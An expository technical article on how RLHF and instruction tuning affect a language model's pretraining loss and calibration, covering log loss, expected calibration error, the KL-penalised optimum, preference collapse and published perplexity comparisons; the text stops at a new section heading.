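# How RLHF affects pretraining loss and calibration, and the use of pretraining data to limit the damage

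## Next-token prediction, RLHF and three ways to measure damage

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights to predict ordinary text (web pages, books, code) as well as possible, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people prefer.

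Post-training changes the weights that pretraining set, and there is reason to expect that this makes the model worse at predicting text. How much worse is hard to say, partly because some researchers measure the model's loss on ordinary text, others the calibration of its probabilities, and others its benchmark scores. A model can get worse on one of these measures while it holds steady or improves on another. The published evidence is fairly strong on calibration and benchmarks but thin on loss, so how well a claim about damage is supported depends on which measure it uses.

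### The next-token distribution and its loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

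The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is about 0.8; if it goes on with "that", about 2.5. Full confidence in the right token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero. Over a text of $N$ tokens the average is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

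where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. When the text comes from the same distribution as the pretraining data, but the developers kept it out of training, $L$ is the pretraining loss.

Many papers report perplexity, $e^{L}$, instead of the loss itself. VIPS's reference entry *Perplexity* gives the usual interpretation, which is that a model with a perplexity of K does about as well as if it were choosing among K equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 2.1 to one of 8.2, so a rise of 0.1 in loss raises the effective number of choices at every token by about a tenth. A base model and the chatbot made from it normally share a vocabulary, so their losses on the same text are directly comparable.

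The logarithm is there for a reason. Statisticians call a way of scoring probability forecasts proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, develop the general theory. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, where lower scores are better, the condition is

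$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

with equality only when $P = Q$. Here $S(P,Q)$ is the expected penalty for the forecast $P$ when outcomes really follow $Q$. The logarithmic score meets this condition.

A small case makes it concrete. Suppose that after a certain phrase "yes" follows 70% of the time and "no" the rest. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.611. At 0.90 the expected loss is 0.765, and at 0.50 it is 0.693. Overstating and understating both cost something. The excess over the minimum (0.154 for the model at 0.90) is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of the model's distribution from the true one,

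$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

a quantity that comes up again in RLHF with different distributions in the two places.

Pretraining therefore pushes a model's probabilities towards real frequencies, even though calibration is not a separate objective. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) describe a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and they argue that a network trained to minimise loss should already have made such an easy improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) expresses the same idea in terms of derivatives. If multiplying a group of probabilities by some factor (and renormalising) would reduce the loss, training has not reached a minimum. Neither argument guarantees that any particular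 base model has accurate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one step of their mechanism and have only partial proofs for the other two. Still, one should expect a base model to be well calibrated, and later training might damage that calibration.

### From base model to RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Most later work starts from this recipe.

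The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training GPT-3 to imitate example responses that contractors had written to some 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but applies it to these examples instead of text from the open web.

Next they trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

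$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of one unit of reward therefore stands for a predicted 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response.

The reinforcement learning proper comes last. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy and the symbol $\pi$, generates a response to a prompt; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights, in deliberately limited steps, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity that PPO tries to make large is

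$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

with the average running over prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. If the policy has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the deduction is $\beta$ times 2.3, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much that hurts. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty so that the policy would not over-optimise the reward model, that is, find responses that score highly without being any good.

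Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that, in practice, one estimates the penalty by generating a response, computing the log-probability of its tokens under both models, and subtracting. The calculation uses no ordinary text, so a policy could in principle stay close to the SFT model on its own responses and still drift a long way in its predictions for a newspaper article. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version with an extra term for pretraining text. The penalty is no longer universal, and Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for tool-using models that omit it.

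### Calibration and expected calibration error

A forecaster is calibrated if things that she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. For a classifier, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p$$

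where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the probability that the model attaches to its prediction. This is a property of a collection of answers. No single answer is calibrated or miscalibrated.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

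$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an invented set of ten answers to multiple-choice questions, in two bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.5 | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20. Confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, and it is too high in both bins. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it.

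ECE has well-known weaknesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the result depends on the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify. If three of the four low-confidence answers in the invented example had been right, the low bin would be underconfident by 0.35 and the high bin would still be overconfident by 0.23, for an ECE of 0.28. With all ten answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.70, and the ECE would be zero. Two papers can therefore correctly report different ECEs for the same model if they use different bins.

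### How the measures come apart

Suppose three hypothetical models judge a long list of true-or-false statements, half of them true. The first gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.70 every time and is right 70% of the time. The second chooses the same answers but gives each a probability of 0.95. The third cannot tell true statements from false ones and always gives both answers 0.50.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss on the answers |
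|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0 | 0.61 |
| Sharpened | 70% | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Base rates only | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

The original and sharpened models get the same score on a benchmark that counts right answers. But the sharpened model's loss is about 50% higher, and higher even than the uninformed model's, because each confident mistake has a loss of 3.0. Dividing all logits by a constant below one is enough to make the probabilities more extreme without changing their order. In the four-word example, a divisor of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Dividing the sharpened model's logits by about 3.5 reverses the sharpening and brings every 0.95 back to 0.70. This repair is called temperature scaling.

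The last row of the table shows why calibration alone is a poor goal. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a multiple-choice example in which a model that puts 25% on each of four options has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25%. Gneiting and Raftery note that a weather forecast which merely repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness (how concentrated a forecast is). A language model that ignored its context and gave every token its overall frequency in the corpus would likewise be calibrated over ordinary text, but its perplexity would be very high.

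Log loss takes in both qualities. Waghmare and Ziegel set out a decomposition that holds for proper scoring rules in general:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty measures how hard the questions are for someone who knows only the base rates, and discrimination measures how much the model's information improves on those base rates once its probabilities are corrected. For the true-or-false list, uncertainty is 0.69. The original and sharpened models both have a discrimination of 0.08, so the whole difference between their losses is 0.32 of miscalibration. A rise in loss after post-training could therefore mean either that the model has lost knowledge and is worse at telling likely continuations from unlikely ones, or that it has kept that knowledge but assigns the wrong probabilities.

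Ordinary supervised learning, like RLHF, can make a model more accurate while making its probabilities worse. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its log loss on those images rose.

The log loss in the table is also not pretraining loss. The formula is the same, but the table applies it to answers to questions, whereas pretraining loss averages over every token of ordinary prose and code, very little of which resembles an exam. A change in one is therefore not a reliable guide to a change in the other. A model could become badly overconfident on exam questions with hardly any change in its pretraining loss, or get noticeably worse at predicting novels and forum posts while its exam results stayed the same.

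### Which probabilities are calibrated

The word "calibration" covers several properties of a language model, and they need not move together.

Calibration over all next tokens is the measure most closely related to pretraining loss. To test it, researchers run the model over ordinary text, collect every case in which it gave some token a probability of, say, 10%, and check whether that token came next in 10% of those cases.

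Answer-letter calibration is narrower. The researcher shows the model a multiple-choice question, reads off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the next token, and treats the largest as the model's confidence. Xiao and colleagues, like many others, rescale the four so that they add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_j=\frac{\pi(j\mid x)}{\sum_{j'\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi(j'\mid x)}$$

Rescaling can hide how much probability the model puts on tokens other than the answer letters. If a model gives A a probability of 0.30, the other letters a total of 0.20, and openings such as "The" the remaining 0.50, its rescaled confidence in A is 0.60. Xiao and colleagues add an instruction to answer with a single letter, which should keep that remainder small. The method suits multiple-choice questions because, as Nakkiran and colleagues observe, one token is the whole answer. It does not work for open questions,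 where "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. For those, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence.

A model can also state its confidence in words, as when a chatbot writes that it is 80% sure. This is the only kind of confidence most users see, but it is ordinary generated text and need not match the model's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which a model does well on token probabilities and badly on stated confidence, and work with the reverse result; for instruction-tuned models, the stated figure is sometimes the better of the two.

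Whether post-training appears to help or harm calibration depends on which notion of calibration is measured. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether the randomness of a model's own generated text matches its log loss on human text. Instruction tuning seems to reduce this error in most of the model families tested. Llama 3 is the exception, and the paper suggests that a faulty tokenizer configuration may be the cause. When calibration is measured on answer letters, instruction tuning usually makes it worse. For instance, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and finds that the tuned versions are visibly overconfident.

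Most published results on RLHF and calibration, including the before-and-after plots in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, measure a model's confidence in the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. This is largely because multiple-choice exams are a convenient source of both a confidence and an undisputed right answer for every question. Developers have largely stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

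## Why training for reward changes a model's probabilities

A model minimises its pretraining loss by giving each continuation the probability with which it really occurs. The RLHF objective combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and neither depends on how often people write each continuation. We can calculate exactly which probabilities maximise this objective, and they usually differ from the true frequencies, even if the SFT model had those right.

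### The optimum under a KL penalty

Average reward is highest when the model always gives a top-scoring response. A model trained with no penalty should therefore end up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or sharing it among responses that tie for the top score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

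The penalty changes the answer. Write $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the penalised objective on a single prompt $x$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

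The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

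Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. They did not discover the mathematics, which comes from an older framework called control as inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof as a known result. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare any two responses $a$ and $b$. The constant cancels, leaving

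$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Two responses with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, however small $\beta$ is. If their rewards differ, the odds between them change by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward.

### An example with two replies

Suppose people answer "Thanks!" with "You're welcome" 60% of the time and "No problem" 40% of the time, and the reference model has learned these frequencies exactly. The reward model scores "You're welcome" higher by 0.05. Under the logistic formula used to fit reward models, that difference corresponds to a predicted chance of only 51% that a labeler prefers "You're welcome".

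If $\beta$ is 0.02, the gap divided by $\beta$ is 2.5. Since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12.2, the odds on "You're welcome" rise from 1.5 to 1 to 18.3 to 1, and its probability rises to about 0.95. The model's expected loss on people's actual replies rises from 0.67 to 1.22 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The loss on each "You're welcome" falls from 0.51 to 0.05 nats, but the loss on each "No problem" rises from 0.92 to 2.96 nats.

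The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$:

| β | Probability of "You're welcome" | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | above 0.9999 | 20.2 |

The smaller values of $\beta$ are realistic. Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed setting in open-instruct, a current open-source training codebase, and GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of weak regularisation. But only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters, and reward models score on different scales, so values of $\beta$ from different projects aren't comparable.

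There is a general expression for the change in loss. Write $Q$ for the true distribution of replies and $L$ for the expected loss on them. Then

$$L(\pi^*)-L(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[r(y)\right]$$

In the example this is 2.04 − 1.50 = 0.54. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the first term is at least the average reward of the reference model's own responses, divided by $\beta$. The loss can therefore fall only if human text has a higher average reward than those responses. If the reference model matches human text, the two averages are equal, and any reward that varies between responses raises the loss.

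Training for reward can lower the loss where the reference model's probabilities are wrong. If people wrote "You're welcome" 95% of the time, the same shift from 0.60 to 0.95 would cut the expected loss from 0.53 to 0.20. A base model that closely fits its pretraining text has little to gain in this way on that text.

### What one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling completely undoes the damage in the example. Training raised the log-odds of "You're welcome" from 0.41 to 2.91, so dividing the logits by about 7.2 brings the probability back to 0.60.

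The second prompt is a thank-you in a text message between friends, where people write "You're welcome" only 30% of the time. The reference model again gives the correct probability, and the reward gap is again 0.05. Training raises the probability of "You're welcome" from 0.30 to about 0.84, and the expected loss from 0.61 to 1.33. No temperature can correct this, because dividing the logits by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5, and training has made the less common reply the more probable one. A temperature can at best flatten the two replies to 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69, which is still worse than the reference model's 0.61. The divisor of 7.2 that corrects the first prompt leaves the probability of "You're welcome" at 0.56 on this one.

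The reward adds an amount to the log-odds, whereas a temperature multiplies them. A single temperature can therefore reverse the change everywhere only if the added amounts are proportional to the original log-odds, which requires the reward to rise linearly with the reference model's log-probability. With $r=c\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the optimum is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power $1+c/\beta$ and rescaled, which is uniform sharpening. A reward model that simply favoured typical replies would have roughly this effect, but one that favoured politeness, length or caution would not, because polite replies, for example, are common in some settings and rare in others. In their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues say that earlier studies consistently found temperature scaling to be the most effective repair for language models, which suggests that much of the change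 on exam questions is close to uniform.

A flipped order doesn't mean that the model has lost the information. Anyone who knew the reward gap could subtract 2.5 from the log-odds in both examples and recover 0.60 and 0.30. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works through a closely related case, a classifier trained with a heavier penalty on one kind of error. If the classifier's real belief in an outcome is $q$ and the weights on the two errors are $w_1$ and $w_0$, its best report is

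$$\frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q+w_0(1-q)}$$

This is the tilt from the example with $w_1/w_0$ in place of $e^{2.5}$. For a fixed belief, it only relabels $q$. Gans is concerned that training also determines which beliefs a model forms. Under his conditions, a loss with preferences built in reduces the benefit of telling cases apart, so the model's beliefs bunch together and no later correction can separate them. He calls this a capability tax. It depends on an assumption about the value of extra information, and he shows that this assumption can fail for common choices of weights.

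### Where the KL penalty applies

The KL penalty holds the policy near a model that predicted text well, but it is computed only on the policy's own responses. The policy's predictions can change by a considerably different amount on text it did not write, so the penalty may not protect pretraining loss.

In the first example, moving "You're welcome" from 0.60 to 0.95 gives a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the reference and raises the loss on people's replies by 0.54. If the policy never produced "No problem" at all, the divergence would be log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, but the loss on people's replies would be infinite, because the model would assign zero probability to 40% of them. A policy that has stopped producing a phrase never samples it, so the penalty no longer depends on how improbable the phrase has become. Lambert calls this direction of the KL divergence mode-seeking and contrasts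 it with the loss in supervised fine-tuning, which averages over the data, as pretraining loss does.

RLHF prompts also differ from most pretraining text, since they are mostly requests and questions addressed to an assistant rather than passages from novels or forum threads. The reference is the SFT model, not the base model, so a policy with zero penalty keeps any increase in pretraining loss that SFT caused. To control pretraining loss directly, a developer needs a term computed on pretraining text, which the pretraining mix adds.

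None of the sources discussed so far states that the KL penalty fails to protect pretraining loss. The argument is inferred from how trainers calculate the two quantities, and it shows only that the penalty doesn't guarantee protection. In practice, the reference model does a lot to keep a policy writing normal language. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output that involved no reference model. On test samples from a preference dataset, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small model, was about 2,340 with the bonus and about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.2 and 5.5 respectively. They suggest that this happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model may score such strings unreliably. They had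 to bring the reference model back to get natural text.

### From the optimum to actual training

Developers end real training runs long before the policy reaches the optimum. A run that covered only a quarter of the distance in log-odds would leave "You're welcome" at 0.74 and the loss at 0.72, compared with 0.95 and 1.22 at the optimum. $\beta$ doesn't always stay fixed either. Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to raise $\beta$ when the policy overshot and lower it when the policy fell short. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold. So the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early doesn't fix the problem, because the policy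 is still moving toward the same target.

Rewards also apply to whole responses, whereas pretraining loss is an average over tokens. One can derive what the optimum implies for a single token $y_t$. For any beginning of a response, let $V$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference model might finish it. Then

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

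Training for reward changes a token's probability only to the extent that choosing that token affects the expected reward. Once the model has written "You're", the word "welcome" is nearly certain both before and after training. Grammar, spelling or earlier words at least partly constrain most tokens in ordinary prose in this way, so the large changes should come at the few points where a response could go in different directions. A divergence of 10 nats over a 500-token response averages only 0.02 nats per token. The average loss could therefore barely change even if the model became badly overconfident at those few points.

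The largest gap in the theory is that it does not predict how RLHF affects text unrelated to the training prompts. The derivation treats each prompt separately, as if the policy were a table with one row per prompt. In such a table, RLHF would change only the rows for its own prompts, and pretraining loss would hardly change. But a neural network uses the same weights for all text, so training on chat prompts also changes its predictions for newspaper articles and computer code. How large these changes are, and whether they do harm, depends on how the network generalises.

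Some evidence suggests that a model's drift on the training prompts helps predict damage elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many different settings, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, accounted for about 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, it accounted for 96%. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction to the RLHF penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs, but in the image experiment the penalty's direction accounted for almost as much of the variation, 93%. A policy that stays close to the original model on its training prompts therefore probably keeps more of its other abilities, even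 though the penalty doesn't measure them.

These experiments measured benchmark accuracy instead of pretraining loss, and the reward was success or failure at a task instead of human preference. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know what mechanism causes the relationship or whether it holds for the largest models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in its own experiments, where some models drifted further but forgot less.

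The experiments in *RL's Razor* also suggest that SFT may cause some of the damage attributed to reward. When models reached the same accuracy on a new task by SFT and by reinforcement learning, those trained by SFT had usually forgotten more. *RL's Razor* attributes this to reinforcement learning reweighting responses the model already produces, whereas SFT can pull the model towards examples it would never have written. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot doesn't show how much of the change came from each step.

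### Preference collapse

A related account compares the model with people's preferences instead of the frequencies of text. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, a model that only maximises reward gives the first response every time, and Xiao and colleagues wanted to know how far the KL penalty corrects this. For a pair of responses, let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model's split between them and $p_{\mathrm{rew}}$ the split implied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The optimum is

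$$p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y_1)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{rew}}(y_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{rew}}(y_1)+p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\,p_{\mathrm{rew}}(y_2)}$$

In general, the trained model's split between two responses matches the reward model's preferences only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Suppose people prefer the second response by 60 to 40, but the reference model's split is 90 to 10 for the first. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model still picks the first 86% of the time. As the reference split approaches 0 or 1, the reward model's preference stops affecting the result, and the trained model almost never picks one of the responses. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, most of the reference splits were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's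 were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability shrinks with every additional token.

In the 2025 paper, Xiao and colleagues use this to explain poor calibration. They argue that after preference training, a model favours the preferred response in a pair more strongly than the share of people who preferred it warrants. The same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, they argue, so the model concentrates its probability on one answer letter whether or not it is correct.

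Preference collapse follows from the same formula as the tilt, so the two accounts don't really conflict, though they differ over what drives the change. In the "Thanks!" example, people's preferences split 51 to 49, and the trained model's replies split 95 to 5. With $\beta$ at 1, the replies would have split 61 to 39. The reference model's leaning therefore explains the move from 51 to 61, and the small $\beta$ explains the move from 61 to 95. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward maximisation itself, which the KL term only counteracts. That explanation seems more accurate when $\beta$ is well below 1.

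*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by following the training updates. Each update raises the probability of a token whose expected reward is even slightly above average, and after enough updates that probability approaches 1. The objective analysed in the paper has no KL penalty, so the analysis describes the limit of very small $\beta$. With a penalty, the probability would level off at its value under $\pi^*$.

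All of these accounts are weakest at explaining why training on chat responses would affect confidence in exam answers. The proportion of labelers who prefer one reply to another is not the probability that an exam answer is correct, and the formula doesn't imply that overconfidence about labelers' preferences will spread to exam answers. That it does spread is another assumption about how the network generalises, though a much easier one to test.

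## Loss on ordinary text after RLHF

There is good reason to expect RLHF to raise a model's loss on ordinary text, but theory can't predict by how much, and few researchers have published measurements. Most of these show a rise. In the open models with published figures, post-training added between 0.1 and 0.7 nats per word. Nearly all of these comparisons are between a base model and a finished chatbot, so they also include any effect of SFT.

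### OpenAI's remark about InstructGPT

OpenAI tracked pretraining loss while developing InstructGPT, but the paper mentions it only briefly, in an appendix. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed four pretraining examples into the PPO updates for every RL episode (one prompt and the policy's response), the loss on the pretraining distribution "would often increase" during training. They don't report the size of the increase. They settled on eight examples per episode as a compromise between training speed and pretraining loss.

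PPO on its own would probably have done more damage, since these runs already included a term that pushes pretraining loss down, but the remark doesn't establish this. Ouyang and colleagues held the weight on the pretraining term constant and explained that more text gives a better estimate of its gradient. Some of the rise in loss with only four examples may therefore have come from noisy pretraining gradients rather than from the reward.

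### Nine corpora before and after RLHF

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested the question directly. They measured the perplexity of two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, and of RLHF models made from them: Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, which both derive from Llama 2, and OLMo RLHF. The nine test corpora fell into four groups:

- typical pretraining text (Wikipedia, the web crawl C4 and arXiv papers)
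- BBC news stories and arXiv papers that appeared after the models were developed
- instruction data (Humpback)
- conversations with assistants (OASST1 and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets)

The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models. Li and colleagues plot the increases without giving the values, so they can't be stated reliably in nats.

The result for conversations is the least expected, since RLHF models are made for chat. RLHF shifts probability towards responses that earn high reward, whereas these datasets contain whatever people and assistants wrote. They also include the users' messages, which post-training usually doesn't teach a model to write.

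A rise in perplexity might mean only that the probabilities have become too extreme while their order has stayed the same. Li and colleagues checked this with LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the model predicts the last word. They counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. Changing the temperature can't affect this count because it doesn't change the order of the words.

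| Llama 2 model | Exact matches, base | Exact matches, RLHF | Wrong guesses, base | Wrong guesses, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 68.4% | 56.7% | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 70B | 67.6% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

The ranking of words did get worse. In the 70B model, exact matches fell by only one point while the average number of wrong guesses rose by 40%, which would make sense if a minority of words had dropped a long way down the ranking. One-point differences in this table probably mean little, since the 70B base model has slightly fewer exact matches than the 7B one despite being ten times the size.

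### Printed perplexities

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) has the most useful numbers. It reports every model's perplexity on the Dundee Corpus and Natural Stories, two English corpora with recorded reading times. The paper tests whether a model's next-word probabilities predict how long readers spend on each word, and finds that tuned models were often worse at this than base models. The rise in loss after tuning is the logarithm of the tuned model's perplexity divided by the base model's.

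| Model | Post-training | Dundee perplexity | Rise (nats per word) | Natural Stories perplexity | Rise (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | including RLHF | 76.4 → 153.5 | 0.70 | 45.2 → 63.7 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | including RLHF | 75.3 → 123.4 | 0.49 | 41.6 → 56.1 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 70B | including RLHF | 78.3 → 112.1 | 0.36 | 37.6 → 52.1 | 0.32 |
| Falcon 7B | SFT only | 97.9 → 131.5 | 0.30 | 49.6 → 63.0 | 0.24 |
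| Falcon 40B | SFT only | 77.7 → 92.5 | 0.17 | 41.5 → 47.3 | 0.13 |

These increases in loss are substantial. The smallest Llama model's perplexity on the Dundee Corpus roughly doubles, as if it had to choose among twice as many words. Larger Llama models show a smaller increase on that corpus, but the increase on Natural Stories is nearly the same at every size, so the table doesn't establish whether RLHF affects larger models less.

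The figures are per word. If a word averages 1.3 tokens, 0.34 nats per word is about 0.26 nats per token. The perplexities are all high because the models had only the current sentence as context. Kuribayashi and colleagues also left out the first and last word of every sentence, partly because tuned models tend to begin with phrases like "Sure, here is my answer". Including the first words would probably have made the increases larger.

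Tuning can raise the ratio of a model's loss on human text to its loss on its own text without making it worse at predicting human text. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, had models score published short stories and their own continuations of the same stories. The human text had roughly two to four times the loss of the model's text, and this ratio was higher for instruction-tuned models than for base models. If a model's loss were 3.0 on the human text and 1.5 on its own, and tuning cut the second figure to 1.0, the ratio would rise from 2 to 3 even though the model's loss on the human text had not changed. Sui also had log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position and gave any other token a value 2 nats below the lowest of those, which limits the recorded loss where tuning might have made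 a human word very improbable.

### Anchor spans and the cost of acting

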